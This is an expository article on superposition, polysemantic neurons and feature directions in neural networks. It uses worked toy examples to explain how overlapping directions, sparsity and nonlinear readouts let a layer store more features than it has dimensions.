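# Superposition, polysemantic neurons and detecting change in a neural network's representations

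## Neurons, features and directions

Superposition is a way for a neural network to store information about many properties of its input in one set of neurons, so that each property involves several neurons and each neuron helps represent several properties. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks, took up the idea to explain why so many neurons respond to unrelated things. Superposition also makes it harder to tell whether further training has changed a network's representation of a property such as honesty, because there may be no single neuron that represents it.

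### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A neural network computes in layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and produces a new list. In the simplest design, each entry in the new list is the output of one neuron. The neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector. The vector has *m* entries, or dimensions, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with *m* axes.

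Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one activation vector for each token's position. At every layer two components read this vector and add something to it: an attention component, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position by itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step as

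h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output.

The vector at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added up to that point. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. For example, the 1.48-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) has 16 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block.

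The 2,048 entries of that residual stream are not neurons in the strict sense. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, reserve the word "neuron" for axes that the architecture makes special. The axes in the feed-forward block are special because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but nothing singles out the axes of the residual stream. For example, multiplying all the word vectors by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by the inverse of M, gives an identical model with completely different axes. It therefore makes little sense to ask what entry 700 of a residual stream means, though it may make sense to ask what a particular *direction* in it means.

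### Reading a direction with a dot product

We read a direction with the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds the results. A neuron takes the dot product of its inputs and its weights before it applies the nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer can read a direction in a single step.

In a layer with two dimensions, a network might add the vector w₁ = (1, 0) when a text is about cats and w₂ = (0.6, 0.8) when its mood is happy. If a text is about a happy cat and both properties have strength 1, the activation vector is (1.6, 0.8). Its dot product with w₁ is 1.6, although the true value for "cat" is 1. The extra 0.6 comes from the happy mood and equals the dot product of w₁ and w₂. This kind of error is called interference. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that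 point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Because w₁ and w₂ both have length 1, their cosine similarity is also 0.6.

A different readout removes the error. The vector b₁ = (1, −0.75) is perpendicular to w₂, and its dot product with (1.6, 0.8) is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, the correct value. For the mood, b₂ = (0, 1.25) also gives exactly 1. The best direction for reading a property can therefore differ from the direction along which the network writes it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the writing direction a "representation vector" and the reading direction a "probe vector". The cat and the mood come from that paper, and the numbers are only for illustration. The paper also separates the claim that activation vectors are weighted sums of fixed directions from the claim that a dot product recovers each weight to within a small error. Earlier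 work often treated these as one claim.

Suppose a third property has its own direction in the same plane. To read "cat" without interference, b₁ would have to be perpendicular to two vectors that point in different directions, and in a plane only the zero vector is perpendicular to both. With three properties in two dimensions, some interference is therefore unavoidable for any readout that uses only dot products.

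### What counts as a feature

The things that a network encodes in its activation vectors are called features, but researchers do not agree on a definition. For their theorems, Garg and colleagues define a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text. This definition is convenient in proofs but too broad elsewhere. As Elhage and colleagues point out, "cat" and "car" seem to be features, whereas "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two.

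Requiring instead that a person can name the property, such as the text being in French or the picture showing a snout, would rule out too much. A network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical structure that chemists have not yet named. Elhage and colleagues preferred a third definition, which they admit is slightly circular: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. Curve detectors, for example, appear in one vision network after another. Smith (2024) objects in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* that this definition also assumes the world has a fixed stock of simple properties. Smith finds it far from obvious that such a stock exists, or whether "dog" and "greyhound" would both belong to it. Smith adds that a network might track an internal quantity, such as how many times it has repeated a step, that corresponds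 to nothing recognisable in the input.

Other writers use "feature" for something inside the network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) write in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, meaning combinations of neurons in a layer. Barez and colleagues define a feature as any geometric structure in the space of activation vectors that both predicts the presence of a concept and influences the behaviour associated with it.

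From here on, a *feature* is a property of the input that the network itself represents, whether or not anyone has a name for it, and *n* is the number of features. The *feature direction* is the vector that the network adds when the feature is present, scaled by the feature's value. A *concept* is a property that a person has picked out in advance, which may or may not be one of the network's features. Defining the property and the vector separately helps when we ask whether the vector has moved while the property stayed the same. The drawback of defining features this way is that a trained network's features are usually unknown, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Researchers have to estimate them from activation vectors or weights, and these estimates can be wrong.

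### The linear representation hypothesis

The example of the happy cat took for granted that a network stores features by adding up directions. In general form, the assumption is

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ,

where h is the activation vector, fᵢ is the value of feature *i* on the input at hand (zero if the feature is absent) and wᵢ is its feature direction, which stays the same from input to input. This is the linear representation hypothesis. It does not make the network as a whole linear. Working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take many nonlinear steps, and the formula describes only how the layer stores the answer.

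Smith distinguished two versions. In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions. In the strong version, all or the vast majority are.

There is good reason to expect at least the weak version to hold, because every neuron begins with a dot product. The next layer can use a feature directly if it lies along a direction, but would need extra steps to unpack a feature in another format. Experiments also support the weak version, although the result can depend on how one describes the feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. The researchers fitted linear probes, simple classifiers that take activation vectors as input, to tell whether a square held a black or a white stone. The probes reached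 only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when the probes instead had to tell whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose stone was on a square rather than its colour. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

The strong version has less support. Language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found a network that keeps several items in the same subspace at different orders of magnitude. Smith argues more generally that finding directions, however many, does little to show that there is nothing else to find.

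Lee and colleagues also object that nothing could refute the weak version, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some" features. They propose that every claim should specify the model, the layer, the feature, the set of inputs and the acceptable error. It should also say whether a property *can be read* from the activation vector or whether the network *uses* it. A probe can show that a property can be read, but showing that the network uses it requires altering the activation vector and checking whether the output changes accordingly. This proposal seems right, and it makes the hypothesis a working assumption to check case by case. The evidence does not support much more than the weak version, but that is enough to justify looking for directions.

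### How the puzzle arose

Directions with a meaning first drew wide attention in word vectors, which early language systems learned from which words appear near each other in text. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The pattern does not always hold. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, solved 75 per cent of such analogies on one test and fewer than 30 per cent on a larger one.

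A word with several meanings poses a problem for this picture, since it has only one vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, showed what happens to the meanings. "Tie" can be a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening, and its vector is approximately a weighted sum:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(garment) + α₂v(drawn match) + α₃v(fasten).

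In their mathematical model of how text is generated, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that meaning. They tested the claim by merging pairs of unrelated words into single artificial words and learning new vectors. With ten such pairs, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual GloVe vectors averaged 0.91. With 30,000 pairs it fell to 0.77, so the sum is an approximation that becomes less accurate as more words are merged.

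Recovering the meanings from the sum is harder, because a single vector can be split into parts in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues addressed this by splitting all the word vectors at once. They searched for about 2,000 shared directions such that each word's vector can be built from only a few of them. The garment sense of "tie" can then be identified by the direction it shares with "shoe" and "jacket". The main tool for finding features in language models today developed from this technique, which is called sparse coding.

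Olah and colleagues spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons in vision networks, mostly in an image classifier called InceptionV1, and believed that most of them made sense. Some detected curves at a particular angle, and others detected dogs' heads from any side. But one neuron, 4e:55, responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting something that cats and cars share, they generated images that excited it as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no hint of a common element. The researchers called such neurons polysemantic, in contrast to monosemantic neurons, which respond to one property. Polysemantic neurons make a network's connections hard to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships.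 The researchers guessed that these neurons arise because the network spreads features over many neurons to fit more features in, and they called this superposition.

Elhage and colleagues found that neurons with one clear meaning are rare in language models. Many researchers stopped studying neurons and turned to directions, but that shift may have gone too far. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that feed-forward neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the learned directions meant to replace them. Neurons therefore remain a serious alternative, although a description that uses few neurons can still include polysemantic ones.

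### Pretraining, fine-tuning and checkpoints

These observations all concern networks at the end of training, but the weights that produce the features change at every training step. A language model starts with random weights and learns during pretraining to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is any later training, in which the model either learns to imitate worked examples (supervised fine-tuning) or is rewarded for good answers (reinforcement learning). Developers now often divide the process into more stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly released family of models, lists pretraining, "midtraining" and an extension to longer texts, followed by supervised fine-tuning, tuning on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

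A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. Researchers can feed the same sentence to earlier and later checkpoints of a model and compare the activation vectors. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, released 16 language models for this purpose, with 154 checkpoints each. All 16 were trained on the same data in the same order, which removes one possible reason for differences between them. Researchers rarely use every checkpoint. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses 27 from Pythia. Of these, 11 are from the first 512 of 143,000 steps, and most of the rest are 10,000 steps apart. Such a schedule can catch rapid changes at the start, but it could miss a brief change later that begins and ends between two checkpoints.

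Comparing checkpoints is hard because the matrix M can change every entry of every activation vector without changing the model's outputs. A difference in the activations may therefore mean nothing. Because of interference, the reading along a fixed direction may also change when neighbouring directions move. This raises two questions. How can a layer hold more features than it has dimensions and still keep them readable? And when a network's weights have changed, how can we tell whether its representation of a particular concept has moved?

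## Polysemantic neurons and superposition are not the same thing

Superposition is one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons we observe. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues against using "polysemanticity" and "superposition" interchangeably, as many people do. The difference affects how much we can conclude from neurons like the one that responded to both cats and cars.

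### Two definitions

Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on describing activations along the neuron axes, since the same activation vectors described with other axes may show no mixing. It also depends on whether someone judges the properties it responds to as unrelated.

Superposition concerns feature directions instead. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if:

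1. every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with that of at least one other feature in the set, so that wᵢ · wⱼ is not zero;
2. a single readout recovers every feature in the set to within a stated tolerance ε.

They measure recovery with

Rᵢ² = 1 − (average squared error in reading feature *i*) / (variance of feature *i*),

and require Rᵢ² to be at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set. A value of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average. With ε = 0.1, the readout must account for at least 90 per cent of each feature's variance. The average runs over the inputs the layer receives, so the same directions can pass on one kind of data and fail on another. Prieto and colleagues speak of linear superposition when a linear readout meets the tolerance, and of non-linear superposition when only a nonlinear one does.

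Neither condition requires a layer to have more features than dimensions. Prieto and colleagues assume that it does, but two features in two dimensions can also meet both conditions. In the happy cat example, the two directions had a dot product of 0.6, and the vectors b₁ and b₂ still recovered both values exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define the packing degree as the size of the largest set of features that meets both conditions, divided by *m*. A packing degree above 1 means that the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions, which is impossible if the features' directions are all perpendicular. People usually mean this stronger claim when they say that a network uses superposition.

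### Three codes for two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two unrelated features along w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1). Each neuron responds to one feature, so both neurons are monosemantic. The directions are perpendicular, so the features are not in superposition.

Rotating both directions by 45 degrees moves them to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The first feature now raises the output of both neurons, and the second raises one and lowers the other, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is still zero, and a dot product with each direction still recovers its feature exactly. Shi and colleagues point out that this code fails the overlap condition, no matter how mixed its neurons look.

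At most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other, so five features can't all have perpendicular directions. If the five directions are evenly spaced, 72 degrees apart, each overlaps with all the others. Whether a readout can recover the features then depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1. When only one is active, the activation vector's dot product is 1 with that feature's direction, 0.31 with each of the two nearest directions, and negative with the other two. Subtracting 0.31, replacing negative results with zero and dividing by 0.69 gives the correct value for all five features. But when two features 144 degrees apart are active together, their sum points along the direction of the feature between them. The readout then gives a positive value for that absent feature and zero for the two that are present.

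If such coincidences are rare enough, the average error stays within the tolerance and all five features are in superposition, with a packing degree of 2.5. The nonlinear step is essential because no linear readout can achieve an R² above 0.4 for five independent, equally common features arranged this way.

Someone who recorded only what each neuron responds to would find polysemantic neurons in both the rotated code and the code with five directions. They could not tell from these recordings which code the layer uses.

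### From polysemantic neurons to a shortage of room

The argument from polysemantic neurons to superposition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Many neurons respond to several unrelated properties.
2. Each of those properties is a feature that the network stores.
3. A network puts several features on one neuron only when it has too few neurons to give each feature its own.
4. Therefore the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

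There is plenty of evidence that many neurons respond to several things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues, who found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an earlier language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations, under 2 per cent, accounted for more than half of their neuron's variance. The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a neuron without a short explanation may have no recognisable meaning rather than several.

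Some apparent polysemanticity also has a simpler cause. A neuron that responds to sentences about lenders and about riversides may be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words and nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They compared pairs of sentences that shared a word but not its meaning with pairs that shared a meaning but not the word. In every model, a shared word made the feed-forward activations more alike than a shared meaning did. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. When they corrected a standard polysemanticity score for this effect in GPT-2, between 6.5 and 10.4 per cent of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this correction conservative, but most of the flagged neurons still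 counted as polysemantic after it.

It is harder to show that the properties we notice are features of the network. The usual method is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, applied this method to BERT, an early transformer, and used random directions as a control. Shi and colleagues report that the top examples for random directions showed a coherent pattern about as often as those for trained neurons. Nothing in training singles out a random direction, so a recognisable pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that the network stores the corresponding property. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns partly to the geometry of BERT's activation vectors and partly to the text collections, which cover only narrow slices of the sentences English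 allows. The evidence for the neuron that responded to cats and cars is better, because Olah and colleagues also generated images from scratch to activate it.

A neuron may also track one property that the observer fails to recognise. A commenter on the essay imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and studies a direction that tracks entropy. The activation rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, so the researcher concludes that the direction is polysemantic. The essay's own example is a small network that multiplies two numbers. A natural way to do so uses the identity

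xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4,

with some neurons responding to x + y and others to x − y. Someone who varied one input at a time would find neurons that respond to both x and y. Yet the problem has only two dimensions, and the network has no need to squeeze anything in.

Neurons can be polysemantic even when each feature could have its own neuron, as in the rotated code, which has as many neurons as features. Training may produce such a code even in feed-forward layers, where the nonlinear function favours features that line up with neurons. According to the essay, this pressure is weak when features are rare, because misalignment causes errors mainly on inputs where both features are active. Noise in training or a penalty on the weights may then outweigh it.

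Features may also overlap because of how they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the days of the week, which a model may place in a shared subspace because it needs their order. This overlap would be useful even in a layer with enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

### Two features on one neuron with room for both

Features can also end up on the same neuron by accident. In the preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte and colleagues worked out how this happens in a toy model with at least as many neurons as features.

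Their network receives *n* possible features, exactly one of which is active on each input, and must reproduce its input after passing it through *m* hidden neurons. Feature *i* has a weight vector wᵢ, with one entry for each neuron. When feature *i* is active, the network's output for feature *j* is ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ). To reproduce every input perfectly, each vector must have length 1, and each pair of different vectors must have a dot product of zero or less. One solution gives each feature its own neuron. Another puts two features on the same neuron, one with weight 1 and the other with weight −1. Their dot product is −1, which ReLU turns into zero, so sharing the neuron causes no errors.

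Training starts with small random weights, so each feature is spread thinly over all the neurons. From there the process has four steps.

First, the network improves by lengthening each wᵢ towards 1, which pushes every weight away from zero in proportion to its size. The training objective also includes a penalty on the total activity of the hidden neurons, and this pushes every weight towards zero with the same constant force λ. Leaving out constant factors, the two forces balance at

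|weight| = λ / (1 − |wᵢ|²),

where |wᵢ| is the length of the feature's list. Weights above this threshold grow and weights below it shrink.

Second, the threshold rises as |wᵢ| approaches 1, eliminating larger and larger weights until the feature depends on a single neuron, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

Third, some pairs of features favour the same neuron. Each pair does so with probability 1/*m*, and there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so we expect about *n*²/(2*m*) collisions.

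Fourth, the outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If they match, activating one feature produces a false output for the other, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, ReLU removes the false output, so both features can stay on the neuron. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, which leaves about n²/4m polysemantic neurons.

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula predicts two or three polysemantic neurons, even though there are 900 more neurons than features. Accidental polysemanticity becomes unlikely only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. The number of polysemantic neurons in the experiments closely matched this prediction. Lecomte later added that the trained weights were all either 0 or close to 1 or −1, so the features had lined up with individual neurons and the mixing did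 not come from a rotation.

Two features that share a neuron in this way meet both of Prieto and colleagues' conditions, because their directions overlap and a readout with ReLU recovers them. But the layer has no more features than dimensions, so even overlap that meets these conditions doesn't prove that a layer has too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

It is unclear how far this applies to real networks. One commenter objected that two features never occur together in the toy data, and predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if they did. The researchers replied that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the effect needed measuring. They also acknowledged that modern networks seldom use this kind of penalty on activity. A later version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, reports that noise in the neurons can produce the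 same result, so the mechanism depends less on that penalty. Shi and colleagues say that the researchers also observed it in trained models. Nobody yet knows what share of the polysemantic neurons in a large language model arose this way.

If a large share of polysemantic neurons are incidental, widening a layer to match its number of features would still leave many of them. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes instead duplicating such a neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training a little longer. The hope is that each copy will take over one feature, but the proposal was untested at the time.

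### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists use the term *mixed selectivity* for neurons that respond to combinations of task variables, such as which picture an animal has seen and which rule it must follow. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the term as neuroscience's name for polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two, which makes sense because the usual argument for mixed selectivity involves using more dimensions, whereas superposition saves them.

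Suppose one neuron responds to variable *a* and another to variable *b*, each of which is 0 or 1. The four possible combinations form a square in a plane. No single weighted sum with a threshold can pick out the cases in which exactly one variable is 1, because those cases lie at opposite corners. If we add a third neuron that responds only when both are 1, the two variables take up three dimensions. A weighted sum of the three responses, a + b − 2ab, is then 1 when exactly one variable is 1 and 0 otherwise.

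Shi and colleagues describe a 2013 study in which Rigotti and colleagues estimated the number of dimensions in neural activity recorded from the prefrontal cortex. After they enlarged the population by resampling the recorded neurons, its activity reached the highest number of dimensions they could estimate. A simulated population with the same amount of noise, in which each neuron responded to only one variable, stayed below that number.

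Recovering the individual variables is a different task, and mixing can make it harder. In a 2015 model by Orhan and Ma, a linear readout of two stimuli lost more accuracy when the stimuli were mixed than when the strength of the neurons' responses was halved. This result does not carry over directly to superposition, because every variable in their model has a value on every trial, whereas superposition benefits from features that are usually absent and from nonlinear readouts that can remove small errors.

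### The evidence in trained language models

The most direct evidence comes from sparse probing. An ordinary linear probe can combine weak signals from every neuron in a layer, so its success does not show which neurons carry the information. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons. According to Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes in 2023 to test the Pythia models for more than a hundred yes-or-no properties of text.

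The middle layers contained single neurons that detected contexts such as French text or program code. Removing one French neuron increased the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion. A neuron can therefore detect a property well even when the model hardly depends on that neuron.

The early layers looked more like superposition. Individual neurons responded to a compound such as "social security" and not to other phrases that contained one of its words, but they also responded to unrelated phrases. For one compound, adding up the activations of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other combinations, even though each neuron was ambiguous on its own. This is what one would expect if a feature were spread over several shared neurons.

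This suggests superposition but does not show that the definition is met. Features that share neurons need not have overlapping directions, as in the rotated code. Each of the three neurons might also track a narrower property, and if the compound is the only phrase with all three properties, the network might have no separate feature for it. The hundred or so properties are also far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward block of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, and Gurnee and colleagues did not try to show that there were more features than neurons.

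A second argument is that language models appear to contain information about far more than a few thousand things, and if a layer represents more than *m* concepts linearly, some of their directions have to overlap. But a model can contain information about something without representing it as a separate feature in any one layer. The essay on polysemanticity notes that the world might contain ten million features and a model 10,000 dimensions wide might represent only ten of them. Sparse autoencoders produce lists of millions of directions for a single layer, but the researcher chooses the length of the list, so that length is not a count of the layer's features. Studies of how a model's error falls as its width increases are also indirect evidence, and they measure overlap only at the model's output.

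Researchers differ in how firmly they state the conclusion. Ivanov and colleagues begin by saying that networks represent far more features than they have dimensions, while Barez and colleagues list superposition among the field's core hypotheses. Shi and colleagues add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of dimensions rather than from rotation or accidents of training. The alternatives are not well established either. The essay that lists them does not demonstrate polysemanticity without superposition in a real model, and its author expects superposition to account for a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity we see.

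The stronger claim is still a hypothesis. To establish it for a particular layer, researchers would have to identify more than *m* of the layer's features, estimate their directions and find one readout that recovers them all to a stated tolerance. Since those features are unknown, most of what researchers know about superposition comes from mathematics and from small networks whose features they chose themselves.

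## How overlapping directions can store more features than dimensions

The smallest case in which overlap is useful has two features and one dimension. Elhage and colleagues used this case to explain what their small networks had learned, and Shi and colleagues calculated its errors exactly.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose two independent features, f₁ and f₂, are each active (1) with probability *p* and inactive (0) otherwise. The layer holds a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second.

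| Active features | Probability | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row contains errors. Both readings there are off by 1, so the total squared error averages 2p². If the network instead stored only the first feature and always guessed 0 for the second, the average squared error would be p. With p = 0.05, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005, while dropping a feature gives 0.05. Sharing has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2.

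This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of sharing because, as Shi and colleagues point out, guessing the dropped feature's average is better than guessing 0. With that guess, the error from dropping the feature is p(1 − p), or 0.0475 in the example, and sharing has a lower error only when p is below 1/3. Sharing also has an advantage when features are not all-or-nothing. In Elhage and colleagues' model, an active feature is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the same calculation gives an error of p²/3 for sharing and p/3 for guessing 0.

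The variance of a feature that is 1 with probability p is p(1 − p), so the share of variance that the ReLU readout recovers is

R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 this is about 0.947, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the two features count as in superposition whenever p is at most 1/11.

The average is good despite complete failure when both features are active. In that case h is 0, just as it is when neither feature is active, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

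### Why a linear readout recovers only half

A linear readout may multiply h by a number and add a constant. The best one for the first feature is h/2 + p. With p = 0.05 it gives 0.55 when only the first feature is active, −0.45 when only the second is, and 0.05 otherwise. Writing v for the variance of each feature, the variance of h is 2v, because h contains both. The covariance of f₁ and h is v, so

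R² = v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2.

The result is the same for every p. Making the features rarer does not help, because this readout is wrong whenever the second feature is active alone, which happens about as often as the first feature is active. The ReLU readout is wrong only when both features are active.

The linear readout's total error is p(1 − p), the same as if the network dropped one feature and guessed its average, so sharing the dimension gains nothing. This is also true of larger layers. For *n* independent features of equal variance in *m* dimensions, the best linear readout explains on average at most m/n of each feature's variance, whatever the directions. For five directions in a plane, this gives the limit of 0.4.

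Prieto and colleagues show that interference can help when features tend to occur together rather than independently. For example, if "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", the increase is often correct. When the features are so strongly related that their values vary in only m independent ways, a linear readout can recover all of them exactly.

For unrelated features, however, a linear probe may explain only half the variance of a feature that a ReLU readout recovers almost perfectly. This is a second reason, after the Othello study, why a failed linear probe does not prove that a feature is absent. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, distinguish reconstructing a feature's value from detecting its presence. In the example above, the linear estimate of the first feature's value scores poorly, but adding a threshold is enough to detect the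 feature. The rule "the first feature is active if h exceeds 1/2" is right on 99.75 per cent of inputs when p = 0.05.

### Three features in a plane

A linear classifier can fail too, and three features in two dimensions are enough to show it. Place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

Three features can be represented in two dimensions by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with a positive value t, the dot products of the activation vector with the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. ReLU turns the two negative values into zero, so all three feature values are recovered exactly, whatever the size of t. But the three directions add up to zero, so when all three features are equally active, the activation vector is zero, the same as when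 none is active.

More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the vector unchanged. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue as the three features. Dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) map to the same point. If at most two of the colours can be present at once, each point represents only one combination.

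When two features are active, the readout determines whether both can be recovered. Suppose the values are 1, 0.4 and 0. The three dot products are 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7, and a plain ReLU returns 0.8, 0 and 0, which loses the second feature. Subtracting the smallest dot product from all three and multiplying by 2/3 recovers 1, 0.4 and 0. This rule is exact whenever at least one feature is absent. Even the plain ReLU has a low average error if the features are rare. With features that are 0 or 1 and p = 0.05, its expected total squared error is about 0.004, compared with 0.05 for storing only two features and guessing 0 for the third.

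*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on three features stored in two dimensions. Each feature ranged from 0 to 1, two were active at a time, and the probe had to classify whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. The training inputs combined features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3. The probe failed on the unseen combination of features 1 and 3, while sparse coding succeeded when given the true directions.

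When the feature directions are 120 degrees apart, only one linear probe correctly classifies every training input by whether feature 1 exceeds 0.5. It checks whether the input's dot product with (1, 0.58), which equals f₁ − f₃, exceeds 0.5. Features 1 and 3 never occur together during training. When they do occur together, feature 3 cancels part of feature 1. If both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the cases in which feature 1 exceeds 0.5.

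Nobody has shown that linear probes fail this badly on language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on eight text-classification tasks, using activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Average accuracy was 95.6 per cent for linear probes and 95.8 per cent for sparse coding with learned directions. These tasks do not hold back particular combinations of concepts from training, and the researchers know of no public benchmark for natural text that does. The toy result is a reason to be cautious about negative probe results, but it does not show how often they mislead.

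### Sparsity, the nonlinearity and the bias

The error shrinks with p² instead of p because of sparsity and the nonlinearity together. The nonlinearity removes errors on inputs where only one feature is active, so the remaining errors require two active features at once, which sparsity makes rare. Neither is enough alone. The linear readout explains half the variance at every p, however sparse the features are, and at p = 1/2 the ReLU readout of the shared dimension has an R² of zero.

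ReLU removes only negative interference. That is enough for the pair and the triangle, because all their overlaps are negative. But an m-dimensional space can hold at most 2m directions without any two having a positive dot product. In a plane the limit is four, so at least two of any five directions must have a positive overlap.

A negative bias, a constant subtracted before ReLU, removes small positive interference by pushing it below zero. The 0.31 subtracted in the code with five directions was such a bias. The subtraction also lowers the reading of the active feature, and dividing by 0.69 corrects this exactly only when the feature is at full strength. A feature with value 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

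Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a larger example with 50 features in 25 dimensions, where the dot product of any two different directions is either 1/7 or −1/7. Six features are active, each with value 1. An inactive feature then has a reading of at most 6/7, and all six active features in their example have higher readings. Subtracting 6/7 and applying ReLU leaves exactly the six active features, and multiplying by 7/3 brings their values back towards 1.

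The example depends on which six features are active. With a different six, an active feature's reading could fall to 2/7, and the bias would remove it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for this arrangement, a single choice of biases can identify the active features in every combination only if at most three are active. With three active, an absent feature's reading is at most 3/7 and an active one's is at least 5/7, so a threshold fits between them. With four active, both readings can be 4/7, so no threshold works for every combination.

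Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, explains that interference can make a threshold give a false positive for an absent feature or a false negative for an active one. Vompa also shows that typical inputs need fewer dimensions than the worst combinations. The benefit of a ReLU readout likewise depends on which inputs it must handle. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and a nonlinear function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold if the probe must work for every sparse combination. Anyone claiming that features are recoverable therefore has to specify the readout and whether the error is an average or a worst case.

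### The lower bound on total overlap

Geometry limits how small the overlaps can be, whatever the readout. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, with n greater than m,

the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j is at least n(n − m)/m.

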